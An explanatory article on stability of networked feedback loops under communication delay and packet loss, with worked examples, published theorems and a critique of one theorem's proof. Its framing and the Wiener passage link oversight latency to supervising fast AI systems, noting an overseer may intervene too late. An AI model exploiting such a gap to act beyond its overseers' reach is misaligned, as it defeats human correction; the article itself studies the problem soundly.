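# Stability of networked control systems under communication delay, and what it implies for oversight of fast AI systems

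## Feedback loops that run over a network

A networked control system is a feedback loop in which measurements or commands travel over a shared communication network. Modern chemical plants, cars and remotely piloted aircraft contain such loops. Messages on the network can arrive late, rarely or never. A controller that keeps a machine steady with fresh data can make it swing more and more widely if the data are old. Since the late 1980s, engineers have studied the conditions under which this happens. Their results may also be relevant to the newer problem of supervising AI systems that act faster than the people or programs watching them can respond, though how far they apply is an open question.

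### The parts of a loop

Engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a motor, an aircraft or a power grid. Sensors measure the quantity that matters, a controller turns the measurements into commands, and actuators such as valves or rudders apply the commands to the plant. The process is a loop because each command changes the plant, which affects the next measurement and therefore the next command. A University of Illinois lecture on control gives the everyday example of a toilet tank, whose mechanism refills it to a set level and then shuts off the water. One drawback of feedback is that it can cause instability if used badly, according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the website of a control textbook.

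A digital controller receives measurements at intervals, and the time between one measurement and the next is the sampling period, h. Between updates, most loops use a hold, which keeps the last value received in force until a new one arrives. Even without a network, then, a sampled loop can act on information up to one sampling period old. The gain, K, measures how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation from the desired state. With a gain of 0.5, a deviation of 10 produces a correction of 5.

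### What the network adds

Engineers began using shared networks in control systems because they need less wiring. *Stability of Networked Control Systems* (Zhang, Branicky and Phillips, 2001) also mentions easier diagnosis and maintenance. In the distributed control systems of the 1970s, each fast loop ran inside a single module, and only on/off signals, alarms and monitoring data crossed the shared line. Cheaper chips later let engineers give every sensor and actuator its own network connection, and real-time measurements and commands then moved onto the network too. The car industry was early to do this. Bosch began a feasibility study in 1983 and announced its in-car network, CAN, in 1986, according to Baillieul and Antsaklis in *Control and Communication Challenges in Networked Real-Time Systems* (2007). They treat the network as a component of the loop, alongside the plant, sensor,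 controller and actuator, because it affects how the whole loop behaves.

The 2001 article and a 2007 survey are the two main sources for the theory. In the article, Zhang, Branicky and Phillips of Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland studied how much delay and data loss a given loop can tolerate. They also tested a method of compensating for delay on the university's campus network. *A Survey of Recent Results in Networked Control Systems*, by Hespanha, Naghshtabrizi and Xu of the University of California, Santa Barbara, collects many groups' results on estimation, stability and controller design and restates them in one notation. Researchers still cite both papers, as in *Separation is Optimal for LQR under Intermittent Feedback* (2026).

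The survey leaves out bit rates (how many bits per second a loop needs) and the effects of quantization (rounding measurements to fit into few bits). It does so because digital networks send data in packets, and a packet uses about the same network capacity whether it holds one useful bit or several hundred. An Ethernet frame, for instance, must carry at least 368 bits of data. The scarce resource is therefore the number of packets per second, and rounding hardly matters, except, as Hespanha and colleagues note, on networks designed for very small packets. Their theorems mainly concern the timing and loss of messages rather than their precision.

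Messages in a networked control loop can be delayed in two places. The sensor-to-controller delay runs from the measurement to its arrival at the controller, and the controller-to-actuator delay runs from when the controller issues a command to when the command takes effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the controller's rule does not change over time, an analyst can add these two delays and any computing time into a single network delay, τ. If sensors timestamp their messages and the clocks agree, the controller can calculate how old a measurement is when it arrives, but when it issues a command, it cannot calculate how long that command will take to get through.

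The way devices take turns determines how regular the delay is. On the Ethernet that Zhang and colleagues describe, two devices that transmit at once both back off, wait a random time and try again, so the delay has no upper limit. DeviceNet, an industrial network based on CAN, lets the higher-priority message through and makes the other wait. In a token ring, each device transmits only on its turn, so the delay is bounded and can even be constant. A constant delay is much easier to analyse than one that changes from message to message.

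Networks lose packets through collisions, failed devices, overflowing buffers and, especially on wireless links, transmission errors. Most networks resend a lost packet, at least for a while. This works for e-mail but is often wrong for control, because by the time the old measurement gets through, the sensor has a newer one to send. Hespanha and colleagues therefore consider protocols such as TCP, which resend until the data arrive, unsuitable for these loops. They also note that a packet overtaken by a later one is effectively lost if the receiver discards outdated arrivals. Under the hold rule, the previous value stays in use for longer when a packet is lost, so the loop runs on older data.

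Finally, one set of measurements may not fit into one packet. DeviceNet packets carry at most 8 bytes, compared with 1,500 for Ethernet, and sensors spread over a large site cannot share a packet. Some readings may therefore reach the controller in time for its next calculation while others arrive too late. The controller then computes its command from a mixture of new and old values, which may not match any state the plant was ever in.

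### Stability, and a run worked by hand

A feedback loop is stable if a deviation from where the system should be dies out over time, and unstable if the deviation grows, whether steadily or in widening swings. The textbook summary on FBSwiki defines stability slightly differently, as the property that bounded disturbances give bounded errors, but the simple loops considered here that meet the first definition also meet the second. For a linear loop with a constant sampling period h and a constant delay τ, engineers check stability using a fixed "step matrix" that turns the loop's state at each sample into its state at the next. The loop is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of that matrix (roughly, every factor by which a single step can stretch a pattern of deviation) has magnitude below one. The combinations of h and τ that pass this test make up the loop's stability region.

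A loop small enough to work out on paper shows what delay does. Let the plant be one that adds each command to its present state, as a tank adds whatever water flows in:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

Here x(k) is the deviation at step k and u(k) is the command. The controller measures the deviation and sets the command to −1.2 times the measurement, so the gain is 1.2 and the controller overcorrects a little. With an up-to-date measurement, x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.2x(k) = −0.2x(k), so at every step the deviation changes sign and shrinks to one fifth of its previous size.

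Now suppose each measurement is one step old when the controller uses it. The rule stays the same, but the loop becomes x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.2x(k−1). In the table, the deviation is 1 at the starting step and at the step before it.

| Step | Deviation, fresh data | Deviation, data one step old | Measurement used (old data) | Command (old data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | −1.2 |
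| 3 | 0.04 | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.24 |
| 4 | −0.008 | −1.16 | −1.4 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 0.52 | −1.16 | 1.39 |
| 6 | −0.0003 | 1.91 | 0.52 | −0.62 |

The delay first causes a wrong command at step 2. The first command has already moved the deviation past zero to −0.2, so the correct command would be a small push upwards. But the controller is still using the earlier measurement of 1, so it pushes down by another 1.2. At step 3 it pushes in the right direction but far too weakly, because it is responding to a deviation of −0.2 when the actual one is −1.4. At step 5 it again pushes away from zero. The amplitude of the swings grows by about 9.5 per cent a step, so each full swing, which takes just under six steps, is nearly 70 per cent larger than the one before. The eigenvalue test gives the same growth rate, because both eigenvalues of the delayed loop's step matrix have magnitude √1.2, or about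 1.095.

If the controller had done nothing, this plant's deviation would have stayed at 1, so the corrections caused all of the growth.

How far the gain would have to come down has an exact answer. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, quotes a theorem that Simon Levin and Robert May published in 1976 in a journal of population biology, where delayed reactions are also common. For data d steps old, the loop above is stable if and only if

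0 < K < 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

The loop is stable for gains below 2 with fresh data, below 1 with data one step old, and below about 0.62 with data two steps old. A gain of 1.2 is between the first two limits, so a single step of delay made the loop unstable. Lowering the gain to 0.8 makes it stable again with data one step old, but the swings shrink by only about 11 per cent a step. With fresh data, the same gain would cut the deviation to one fifth at each step.

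The same example supports Baillieul and Antsaklis's remark that delay matters much more than accuracy in control. In communication theory, accuracy usually matters more, and a receiver will wait longer to get a message right. Suppose the sensor in the example reads 60 per cent too high but reports at once. The effective gain is then 1.92, still below 2, so the deviation slowly dies out. A perfectly accurate sensor whose reports arrive one step late makes the same loop unstable. The comparison depends on the gain, and a loop with a very low gain would remain stable under both faults.

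### Two ways of being late

In the worked run, a stale correction pushed the wrong way. A correction can also come too late even if it has the right sign and uses fresh data, because the deviation has grown beyond what the actuators can correct. This can happen when the plant is unstable, meaning that its deviations grow at a rate a if nothing is done.

Suppose a plant's deviation doubles at every step and its actuator can remove at most 1 per step. A deviation of 0.3 is harmless if the controller acts immediately, because a command of −0.6 cancels the doubled deviation of 0.6. If the actuator does nothing for two steps, the deviation reaches 1.2. Full-strength correction from then on gives 1.4, then 1.8, then 2.6. Once the deviation has passed 1, doubling adds more than the actuator can remove, so no controller can bring the plant back. The useful control window is the time after a deviation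 begins during which some available command can still correct it. Its length depends on the growth rate, the strength of the actuators and the size of the first deviation.

Stein (2003) explains that when actuators have limited strength, feedback can bring an unstable plant back only from small enough deviations. Stein illustrates growth rates with a stick balanced on the hand. Shorter sticks are harder to balance, and very short ones impossible, because the tilt grows faster. Stein gives the growth rate as √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L the length, so a small tilt doubles in roughly 0.22 seconds for a one-metre stick and in half that time for a 25-centimetre stick. Baillieul and Antsaklis make a related point about data rates. One bit every second and 1,000 bits every 1,000 seconds are the same average rate, but if data arrives only every 1,000 seconds, an unstable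 system with limited actuators may be past recovery by the time the next batch arrives.

The idea that human supervision could fail in this way is older than networked control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that people may be too slow to control their machines even when they have the power to do so. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall, and warned that with a machine working faster than we can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". For AI, the driver corresponds to an overseer, a person or program that watches a system and can stop or correct it. Wiener had no measurements of how long people take to react or how fast the harm grows, so his argument shows that the chance to intervene can pass before anyone acts, but not how often it does.

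The two kinds of lateness need opposite remedies. A controller that is overcorrecting on old data should react more weakly, or wait until the measurements show the effect of its last command. If the window is closing, waiting causes the damage. A delayed loop around an unstable plant has both problems. Its gain must be high enough to outpace the growth but low enough not to overcorrect, and the range of gains that does both narrows as the delay increases.

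## Theorems on delay and sampling

In the hand-worked run, each measurement was exactly one step old. On a real network, a command usually takes effect partway through a sampling period, so the plant spends part of each period under the old command and the rest under the new one. Zhang and colleagues modeled this case. When every message has the same delay, their model gives an exact test of whether the loop is stable.

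### One period, two commands

The plant in the model is linear and runs in continuous time:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the plant's deviations, such as those in position and speed, and u is the command. The matrix A describes how the plant moves by itself, and B describes how a command affects it. The sensor measures x every h seconds. The controller computes u = −Kx as soon as a measurement arrives, and the actuator applies the command immediately on receipt, τ seconds after the measurement.

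Suppose that τ is shorter than h. For the first τ seconds of period k, the previous command u(k−1) is still in force. The new command u(k) then acts for the remaining h − τ seconds. Adding the two pushes to the plant's own motion gives

x(k+1) = Φx(k) + Γ₀u(k) + Γ₁u(k−1)

The matrix Φ = e^(Ah) maps the state to its value h seconds later when no command is applied. Γ₀ is the integral of e^(As)B for s from 0 to h − τ, and it gives the effect of the new command on the state at the end of the period. Γ₁ is the same integral from h − τ to h, and it gives the effect of the old command.

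The present deviation is therefore not enough to predict the next one, because the previous command matters too. Zhang and colleagues add that command to the state, so that z(k) contains both x(k) and u(k−1). Substituting u(k) = −Kx(k) then gives a single step matrix (the semicolon starts a new row):

z(k+1) = Mz(k), with M = [Φ − Γ₀K, Γ₁ ; −K, 0]

The eigenvalue test now applies to M. If the delay is longer than one period but always spans the same number of periods, several commands are in transit at once. The state must then include all of them, which makes the matrix larger, but the test is the same. The bookkeeping becomes tedious only when the number of periods spanned varies, because none, one or several commands may then arrive within a single period.

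### The stability region of an integrator

The simplest plant is the integrator, dx/dt = u, which accumulates whatever the controller sends, as a tank does. For this plant Φ = 1, Γ₀ = h − τ and Γ₁ = τ, so

M = [1 − hK + τK, τ ; −K, 0]

A two-by-two matrix with trace T (the sum of its diagonal) and determinant D has both eigenvalues below one in magnitude exactly when |D| < 1 and |T| < 1 + D. Here D = τK and T = 1 − hK + τK. The condition on D gives τ < 1/K. The condition −T < 1 + D becomes hK − 1 − τK < 1 + τK, or τ > h/2 − 1/K. The remaining condition, T < 1 + D, only requires hK to be positive. For delays shorter than one period, the stability region is therefore

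max(h/2 − 1/K, 0) < τ < min(1/K, h)

With no delay at all, the loop is stable for h below 2/K.

For sampling periods h up to 1/K, the loop is stable for any delay up to a full period. For h between 1/K and 2/K, it is stable for delays up to 1/K. Beyond 2/K, the loop is unstable with no delay, but some delays make it stable. The range of stabilizing delays narrows as h grows and vanishes at h = 4/K.

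With K = 1 and h = 3, each step with fresh data multiplies the deviation by 1 − 3 = −2, so it runs 1, −2, 4, −8. If τ = 0.75 and no command is in force at the start, the deviation runs 1, −1.25, 0.81, −0.08, −0.51, 0.70, −0.49, 0.09. It decays to zero because the eigenvalues have magnitude √0.75, or about 0.87.

The second period shows why. The deviation starts at −1.25, and without delay a command of +1.25 would act for three seconds and carry it to +2.5. With the delay, the old command of −1 acts for another 0.75 seconds and takes the deviation down to −2. The new command then acts for only 2.25 seconds and brings it to 0.81. The loop overshot because it held each correction for too long. The delay shortens each new correction and partly offsets it with the previous one, which has the opposite sign. Lowering the gain works far better, since with K = 1/3 and fresh data the same loop removes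 the whole deviation in one step.

Delay can also help by supplying information that the controller lacks. Liu, Selivanov and Fridman (2019), in *Survey on time-delay approach to networked control*, give an example that amounts to

d²x/dt² = −2x(t) + 0.1 dx/dt + x(t − τ)

Without the last term, this is a spring whose swings slowly grow, because the term 0.1 dx/dt pushes in the direction of motion. Feeding back the position without delay only makes the spring softer. But for a short delay, x(t − τ) is roughly x(t) − τ dx/dt, so feeding back the delayed position also adds damping, which outweighs the push once τ exceeds about 0.1. The exact range of constant delays that stabilise the loop is 0.10017 to 1.7178.

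### The limit for very fast sampling

If a loop samples very often, the hold adds almost nothing to the age of the data and only the network delay matters. The integrator loop becomes

dx/dt = −Kx(t − τ)

At the edge of stability the loop swings for ever with constant amplitude, so try x = cos(ωt). The left side is −ω sin(ωt) and the right side is −K cos(ωt − ωτ). The two agree when ωτ = π/2 and ω = K, which means Kτ = π/2. The loop is stable with no delay, and as the delay grows it can lose stability only by passing through a steady swing of this kind. It is therefore stable for

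Kτ < π/2 ≈ 1.57

The steady oscillation has a period of 4τ, so each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The correction is therefore strongest as the plant's state passes through zero, when no correction is needed.

The Levin–May condition for data d steps old leads to the same limit. With a fixed delay τ and a sampling period of τ/d, it becomes Kτ < 2d cos(dπ/(2d + 1)). The right side is 1 for one step of delay, 1.24 for two and 1.49 for ten, and it approaches π/2 as d grows. Sampling more than once per delay therefore raises the tolerable gain by at most 57 per cent, and ten samples per delay already raise it by 49 per cent.

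On a shared network, however, the delay varies. Zhang and colleagues point out that faster sampling adds to the network's load, which lengthens the delay. Suppose that 50 sensors share a line that needs 0.01 seconds per message, and that each sensor serves an integrator loop with K = 1. A full round of messages then takes half a second. If every sensor sends once a second, no message waits longer than half a second, and all the loops are stable. If every sensor sends every 0.4 seconds, the backlog grows by 0.1 seconds each round. After 16 rounds the newest message waits 1.6 seconds, which is past the limit, and the wait keeps growing. Discarding old messages when new ones are ready would prevent the queue, but each sensor would still get through only once every half second, so the extra samples would not help.

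### Exact limits and guaranteed ones

The eigenvalue test requires a constant sampling period and a constant delay, but traffic on a shared network seldom allows either. In *Stability Analysis of Networked Control Systems*, Walsh, Ye and Bushnell (2002) looked for a guarantee of stability that holds for any irregular pattern of transmissions, provided that the gap between transmissions never exceeds a limit they called the maximum allowable transfer interval. Staying within such a limit is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a loop that exceeds it may still be stable.

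Zhang and colleagues compared an early version of the bound with the true limit for this plant:

A = [0, 1 ; 0, −0.1], B = [0 ; 0.1], K = [3.75, 11.5]

The example system can be pictured as a ten-kilogram cart with slight friction, whose controller receives its position and speed. The theorem guaranteed stability for transfer intervals up to 0.00027 seconds. Zhang and colleagues generalised the formula, tried 200 random choices of its free matrix, and raised the bound to 0.00045 seconds. According to the eigenvalue test, the loop is stable for constant sampling periods up to 1.7 seconds. At that period the controller needs less than one message a second, compared with about 3,700 under the original bound.

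The formula itself shows where a factor of more than 6,000 went. Walsh and colleagues start from a loop that is stable without the network and treat the network error, the difference between the last received value and the current one, as a disturbance. They measure the loop's stability with a Lyapunov function, V = xᵀPx, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling as long as nothing disturbs the loop. For a single sensor node the bound is

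1 / (16 λ₂ r (r + 1) ‖A‖²), with r = √(λ₂/λ₁)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P, and ‖A‖ is the greatest rate at which the matrix of the whole networked loop (plant, controller and network error together) can change any combination of its variables. For the cart, the factors in the denominator are 16, 3.23, 2.66, 3.66 and 7.47. Their product is about 3,750, and one second divided by 3,750 is 0.00027 seconds.

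Each factor represents a worst case, but the worst cases belong to different directions of motion, and no run of the cart meets all of them at once. Norms also ignore signs, so a push towards zero counts the same as an equally strong push away from it. The proof therefore takes almost no account of the controller correcting errors between messages.

The loss can be much greater for larger plants. Walsh and colleagues simulated an unstable chemical reactor with two inputs and two outputs, whose messages arrived at random times. The loop remained stable with average gaps of around 0.06 seconds between messages, while the theorem gave a bound of tens of nanoseconds, roughly a million times shorter. They attributed the difference to the Bellman–Gronwall lemma, a standard inequality used to bound how fast the error can grow. But the simulations also showed that a designer who assumed constant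 gaps would underestimate the network capacity needed to meet targets for overshoot and settling time.

A better argument of the same general kind recovers most of the loss. Hespanha and colleagues restate a theorem by Nešić and Teel, which guarantees stability if every transfer interval is shorter than

(1/L) ln((L + γ) / (ρL + γ))

L is the rate at which the network error grows by itself between transmissions, γ measures how strongly an error adds to its own later growth by moving the plant, and ρ is the fraction of the error that remains after a transmission. If one packet refreshes everything, ρ is zero. For the integrator, L and γ both equal K, so the bound is (ln 2)/K, about 0.69/K, while the true limit is 2/K. If the cart's error is defined as the difference between the command in force and the one that fresh data would give, L is 1.15 per second, γ is about 1.19 per second, and the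 bound is 0.59 seconds. That is about a third of the true limit and about 2,000 times the earlier guarantee. The improvement comes from γ, which is based on how the controlled cart responds to an error rather than on a product of separate worst cases.

Later work closed the rest of the gap for this cart. *Convex conditions for robust stability analysis and stabilization* (Briat, 2013) lists the limits that successive methods had proved for it under irregular sampling: 0.869 seconds, then 1.113, 1.695, 1.723 and 1.7294. The eigenvalue test gives the same 1.7294 seconds as the exact limit for constant sampling. Constant sampling is a special case of irregular sampling, so no method can prove a larger limit for irregular sampling. Nearly the whole factor of 6,000 therefore came from the method of proof, not from irregular timing. Briat's own method reached 1.7279 seconds with 192 unknowns for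 the computer to find, while the most accurate method needed 1,256.

Briat also proved that the growing spring, which needs old data to be stable, can be stabilized with sampling and a hold instead of a constant delay. The loop is stable for any pattern of sampling intervals between 0.4 and 1.827 seconds, even an irregular one. Very fast sampling would make it unstable because the data would be too recent to damp the motion.

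More recent papers extend such guarantees to harder cases. *Improved stability conditions for systems under aperiodic sampling* (2021) seeks the largest safe sampling interval from either a model or measured data alone, so the engineer need not know A and B. *Stabilization of singularly perturbed networked control systems over a single channel* (2025) deals with plants that have a slow part and a fast part. In its example, stability is guaranteed when slow messages are 324.1 to 360.1 milliseconds apart and fast ones are at most 18 milliseconds apart. *Observer Design for Networked Linear Systems with Fast and Slow Dynamics* (2025) applies similar bounds to estimating a plant's state from noisy measurements, with limits of 150 milliseconds for the slow part and 7 for the fast part. There, allowing longer intervals typically increases the final error, so the largest stable interval is not necessarily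 a good choice.

Ordinary networks can meet intervals of this length, but not intervals of nanoseconds. Stability is harder to establish for nonlinear plants because they have no single step matrix whose eigenvalues would determine it. Hespanha and colleagues warn that even the conditions of Nešić and Teel's theorem may be difficult to verify.

### Delays that vary

When the delay changes from message to message, the step matrix changes too, and testing each matrix separately is not enough to establish stability. The matrices [0, 2 ; 0, 0] and [0, 0 ; 2, 0] have only zero eigenvalues, and a loop that used either one at every step would come to rest within two steps. But their product has an eigenvalue of 4, so a loop that alternates between them can quadruple its deviation every two steps.

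One remedy is to find a single Lyapunov function that falls at every step, whichever matrix applies. In the survey's version, the loop is stable if some positive definite matrix P satisfies

MᵀPM − P < 0

for the step matrix M of every sampling interval and delay in the permitted ranges. (The inequality means that zᵀPz shrinks whatever the state z is.) Because the quantity shrinks at each step, the order of the delays makes no difference. In practice, engineers check a finite grid of intervals and delays, which a computer can do easily, although the grid leaves the values in between unchecked. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing to find P does not show that the loop is unstable.

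A varying delay can destabilise a loop that is stable at every constant delay within the same range. Liu and colleagues give the example of the integrator loop with K = 1, which is stable for constant delays below π/2, or about 1.571 seconds. If the delay can vary freely, stability is guaranteed only below 1.5 seconds, and some patterns with longer delays make the loop unstable.

One can construct such a pattern by hand, with delays between 0 and 1.55 seconds. The deviation starts at a peak of 1, and the controller has just received that value. No newer measurement arrives for 1.55 seconds, so the command stays at −1 and the deviation falls to −0.55. For the next second, measurements arrive 1.55 seconds late. These readings come from the first second of the fall and run from 1 down to 0, so the deviation falls by another 0.5, to −1.05. The controller then receives a current measurement, and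 the same sequence begins in the other direction. Each half-swing is 5 per cent larger than the one before. If the longest delay were exactly 1.5 seconds, the swings would repeat without growing.

Delaying every message as much as the slowest one would stabilize this loop. Hespanha and colleagues describe a buffer at the receiver that does this by holding early packets until all have the same delay. A constant delay of 1.55 seconds is just within the stable range, although the loop would settle very slowly.

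The table lists the limits for the integrator loop. Each number is a limit on the product of K and the age of the oldest data the controller uses.

| Timing | Limit | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with a hold, no network delay | 2 | Exact |
| Constant delay, continuous measurement | 1.571 | Exact |
| Freely varying delay | 1.5 | Exact |
| Freely varying delay, simple Lyapunov proofs | 1 | Guarantee only |
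| Sampling with a hold, Nešić–Teel bound | 0.69 | Guarantee only |

Sampling, network delay and packet loss all make the controller act on old data, and the survey shows how to treat them as one time-varying delay. With a sampling period h and a delay τ, the data in use are τ seconds old right after a measurement takes effect, and their age grows to h + τ by the time the next one does. Each lost packet in a row lets the age grow for another h seconds, so with at most m consecutive losses the data are never older than (m + 1)h + τ. A loop with a sampling period of 0.1 seconds, a delay of 0.05 seconds and at most two consecutive losses never uses data older than 0.35 seconds. For the integrator, any gain below 1.5/0.35, or about 4.3 per second, is then safe whatever the order of losses. This description also holds when delays are longer than a sampling period, where the step-matrix model becomes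 awkward.

A proof that covers every possible delay pattern includes many that sampling cannot produce, so its stability limit can be too strict. A sampled integrator with K = 1 is stable up to h = 2, but a proof that allows any variation in the delay can guarantee stability only up to h = 1.5. Liu and colleagues describe a method that Fridman introduced in 2010 to avoid this problem. The Lyapunov function includes a term that resets to zero at each new measurement, so the proof can use the fact that the data age steadily until the next measurement replaces them.

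Another way to lose less is to measure the delay's variation from a better starting point. *A Non-Conservative Stability Criterion for Networked Control Systems with time-varying Packet Delays* (Steinberger and Horn, 2021) splits the delay into a constant part that the controller is designed for and a variation around it. The paper then applies the small-gain theorem, under which a loop is stable if the worst-case amplifications of its two parts multiply to less than one. Suppose the delay varies between 0 and 10 steps. If the packets are numbered, so that the receiver can ignore outdated ones, the best constant part is 5 steps and the variation has a worst-case amplification of 5. Without numbering, an old packet can overwrite a newer one, and the lowest achievable worst-case amplification is 9.09. Numbering the packets therefore lets the rest of the loop amplify errors almost twice as much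 without failing the test.

### Stable only in alternation

Conversely, step matrices can combine to make a loop stable even when none of its modes is stable on its own. Zhang and colleagues show this with the same cart, sampled every 0.3 seconds. Its position and speed travel in separate packets that take turns, so at each step the controller receives one new reading and keeps the old value of the other.

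If only position packets arrived, the old speed reading would add a constant push, and the cart would come to rest in the wrong place. If only speed packets arrived, the old position reading would keep the cart moving forever, at 0.3 metres a second if the reading were stuck at one metre. In both cases the reading that never changes gives the step matrix an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so neither mode passes the stability test.

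When the packets alternate, the product of the two matrices describes the loop, and all its eigenvalues have magnitude below one. The largest is about 0.76, so the slowest part of the deviation shrinks to 76 per cent every 0.6 seconds. A controller with continuous access to both readings would bring it to 74 per cent in the same time, so splitting the data slows the decay very little. The proof depends on strict alternation, which a token ring can provide. On a network that ranks messages by priority, such as DeviceNet, heavy traffic could hold back one of the readings for many periods, and the product would no longer describe the loop.

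## Theorems on packet loss

If a network never loses more than m packets in a row, the losses only make the data older, and the limits on the age of data apply. Few networks have a guaranteed bound like this. An engineer more often knows a long-run average, such as 70 per cent of packets delivered, or the probability that the next packet will be lost. Neither figure is enough to determine whether a loop is stable, because stability also depends on the pattern of losses.

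### Stability from a delivery rate

Zhang and colleagues model the network between sensor and controller as a switch. For a fraction r of the sampling instants the switch is closed and the controller receives the new measurement. Otherwise the packet is lost and the controller keeps the last value it received. The state of the loop consists of the plant's state x and this held value y, and there are two step matrices:

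delivered: M₁ = [Φ, −ΓK ; Φ, −ΓK]

lost: M₂ = [Φ, −ΓK ; 0, I]

The first row is the same in both, because the plant always responds to the held value. The second row either copies the new state into the held value or leaves the held value unchanged.

The loop need not shrink at every step, as long as it shrinks on average. Using a theorem by Hassibi, Boyd and How, Zhang and colleagues look for one Lyapunov function V = zᵀPz, where z contains x and y, and two factors α₁ and α₂ with

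M₁ᵀPM₁ ≤ α₁⁻²P and M₂ᵀPM₂ ≤ α₂⁻²P

A delivery then divides √V by at least α₁. A loss may increase √V, but by no more than a factor of 1/α₂. The loop is stable if

α₁^r α₂^(1−r) > 1

Their example is again the slightly damped cart, sampled every 0.3 seconds with 70 per cent of packets delivered. They found a matrix P with α₁ = 1.1288 and α₂ = 0.7552, so each delivery shrinks √V by at least 11 per cent and each loss enlarges it by at most 32 per cent. The product 1.1288^0.7 × 0.7552^0.3 is 1.0006, so the loop barely passes. With the same two factors it would fail if 69 per cent of packets were delivered, although another P might give better factors.

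The test covers every pattern of losses with the given long-run average, but it does not limit how large the deviation becomes in the meantime. *Stability results for networked control systems subject to packet dropouts* (Kellett, Mareels and Nešić, 2005) proves a version for random losses that also bounds the probability of a large deviation at any given step. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent losses. For the cart at 70 per cent delivery, the margin is so small that this bound takes about 4.5 million steps, or roughly two weeks, to fall below 1 per cent. If disturbances also act on the plant, the probability that the deviation exceeds a given size need not approach zero, because several large disturbances may arrive during a run of losses.

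### A theorem that fails when packets are rare

Zhang and colleagues also studied how low the delivery rate r can go. Their Theorem 8 covers marginally stable plants, whose deviations neither grow nor all die out without control. If the loop for such a plant is stable with every packet delivered, it is stable for every r above zero. Their Example 6 applies this to the cart.

The integrator with K = 1 is a counterexample to the theorem. Sampled every 0.3 seconds without losses, it multiplies its deviation by 0.7 at each step, so it meets the theorem's conditions. If only every tenth packet arrives, the controller holds each command for three seconds, and the deviation doubles from one delivery to the next, as in the earlier run with h = 3.

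The cart fails in the same way. When every tenth packet arrives, its state changes from one delivery to the next by the matrix

Φ(3) − Γ(3)K = [−0.531, −2.102 ; −0.972, −2.240]

The eigenvalues are about 0.28 and −3.05, so the deviation roughly triples every three seconds. This agrees with the article's limit of 1.7 seconds for constant sampling. With evenly spaced deliveries, the cart is stable if every fifth packet arrives (1.5 seconds apart) and unstable if every sixth does (1.8 seconds apart). The article also shows a simulated run that settles with 20 per cent of packets delivered, consistent with this calculation.

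The error is in the last step of the proof. Write β₁ = α₁⁻² and β₂ = α₂⁻² for the factors by which V itself changes. The test then requires

r > log β₂ / (log β₂ − log β₁)

Each factor is at least the square of the largest eigenvalue of its step matrix. For a marginally stable plant, this lower limit is 1 for β₂. Both factors must come from the same matrix P, and no P achieves both lower limits. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless insert both limits, which makes the right side zero.

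For the integrator, one can work out the conflict by hand. Up to scale, any V has the form (x + cy)² + qy², with q positive. Suppose the deviation x is 1 and the held value y is 0, so that V = 1. A delivery copies the deviation into the held value, and V becomes (1 + c)² + q. V can therefore fall at every delivery only if q is below 1. In a step without a delivery, the held value changes x by −0.3y. If q is below 1, this raises V by more than 34 per cent for some combination of x and y, whereas Theorem 8 allows no increase. Even if deliveries shrank V as fast as the eigenvalue allows, the test could not prove stability for any delivery rate below 29 per cent.

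The rate alone does not determine whether the loop is stable. Suppose the integrator still receives one packet in ten, but in blocks of 20 deliveries followed by 180 losses. The first nineteen deliveries each multiply the deviation by 0.7, and the long gap after the twentieth multiplies it by −53.3. Over the whole minute, the deviation shrinks to about 6 per cent of its starting value. The loop that was unstable with evenly spaced packets is now stable, although a disturbance just before the gap would grow more than fiftyfold before the next packet arrived.

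There seems to be no published correction to Theorem 8. The 2007 survey by Hespanha and colleagues restates the averaging test (with r as the share of packets lost) but omits the theorem. The result for 70 per cent delivery is unaffected because it depends only on the test. Theorem 8 would also hold for the integrator if the actuator did nothing after a loss instead of repeating the old command, since the deviation would then stay constant until the next delivery.

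### The critical loss probability

If losses are random, an engineer can ask whether the average squared deviation stays bounded, in which case the loop is mean-square stable. For the integrator with a hold, the answer is exact. Suppose that each packet independently arrives with probability r. Between two deliveries n steps apart, the deviation changes by a factor of 1 − nhK. The average of n is 1/r and the average of n² is (2 − r)/r², so the average squared factor is below one exactly when

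hK < 2r / (2 − r)

With hK = 0.3 and random packet loss, the controller must receive more than 26 per cent of the packets. If the received packets are evenly spaced, one in six, or 17 per cent, is enough. Random loss raises the requirement because a long gap between received packets does more harm than a short gap does good.

Unstable plants are less forgiving. Consider

x(k+1) = λx(k) + u(k) + w(k)

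where w is a random disturbance with variance σ² and λ is the factor by which a deviation grows in one sampling period (e^(ah) for a growth rate a). A delivered packet shows x exactly. The controller knows λ and its own commands, so it can cancel everything except the disturbances that have struck since the last delivery. Let p be the probability of losing a packet. The chance that exactly i packets have been lost since the last delivery is (1 − p)pⁱ, the distribution that *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs* (2026) uses in a case study of the same kind. A disturbance that is j steps old has grown by λʲ, and the chance that it is still uncorrected is pʲ. The average squared deviation is therefore

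σ²(1 + pλ² + (pλ²)² + …) = σ² / (1 − pλ²)

The sum is finite exactly when p < 1/λ². If the deviation grows by 20 per cent each step, the controller can lose up to 69 per cent of the packets. If it doubles each step, the limit is 25 per cent.

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, proved that such a threshold exists for general linear plants with noisy sensors. They studied the Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a plant's state from noisy measurements, and assumed that each measurement is lost independently with a fixed probability. Above a critical loss probability, the average squared estimation error is unbounded. This critical probability is at most 1/λ², where λ is now the magnitude of the plant's largest eigenvalue. It equals 1/λ² if each measurement determines the whole state, or if the plant has only one unstable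 eigenvalue. In a simulation of a plant with a growth factor of 1.25, for which the critical loss probability is 64 per cent, the error grew dramatically when 70 per cent of the measurements were lost, but not when 60 per cent were.

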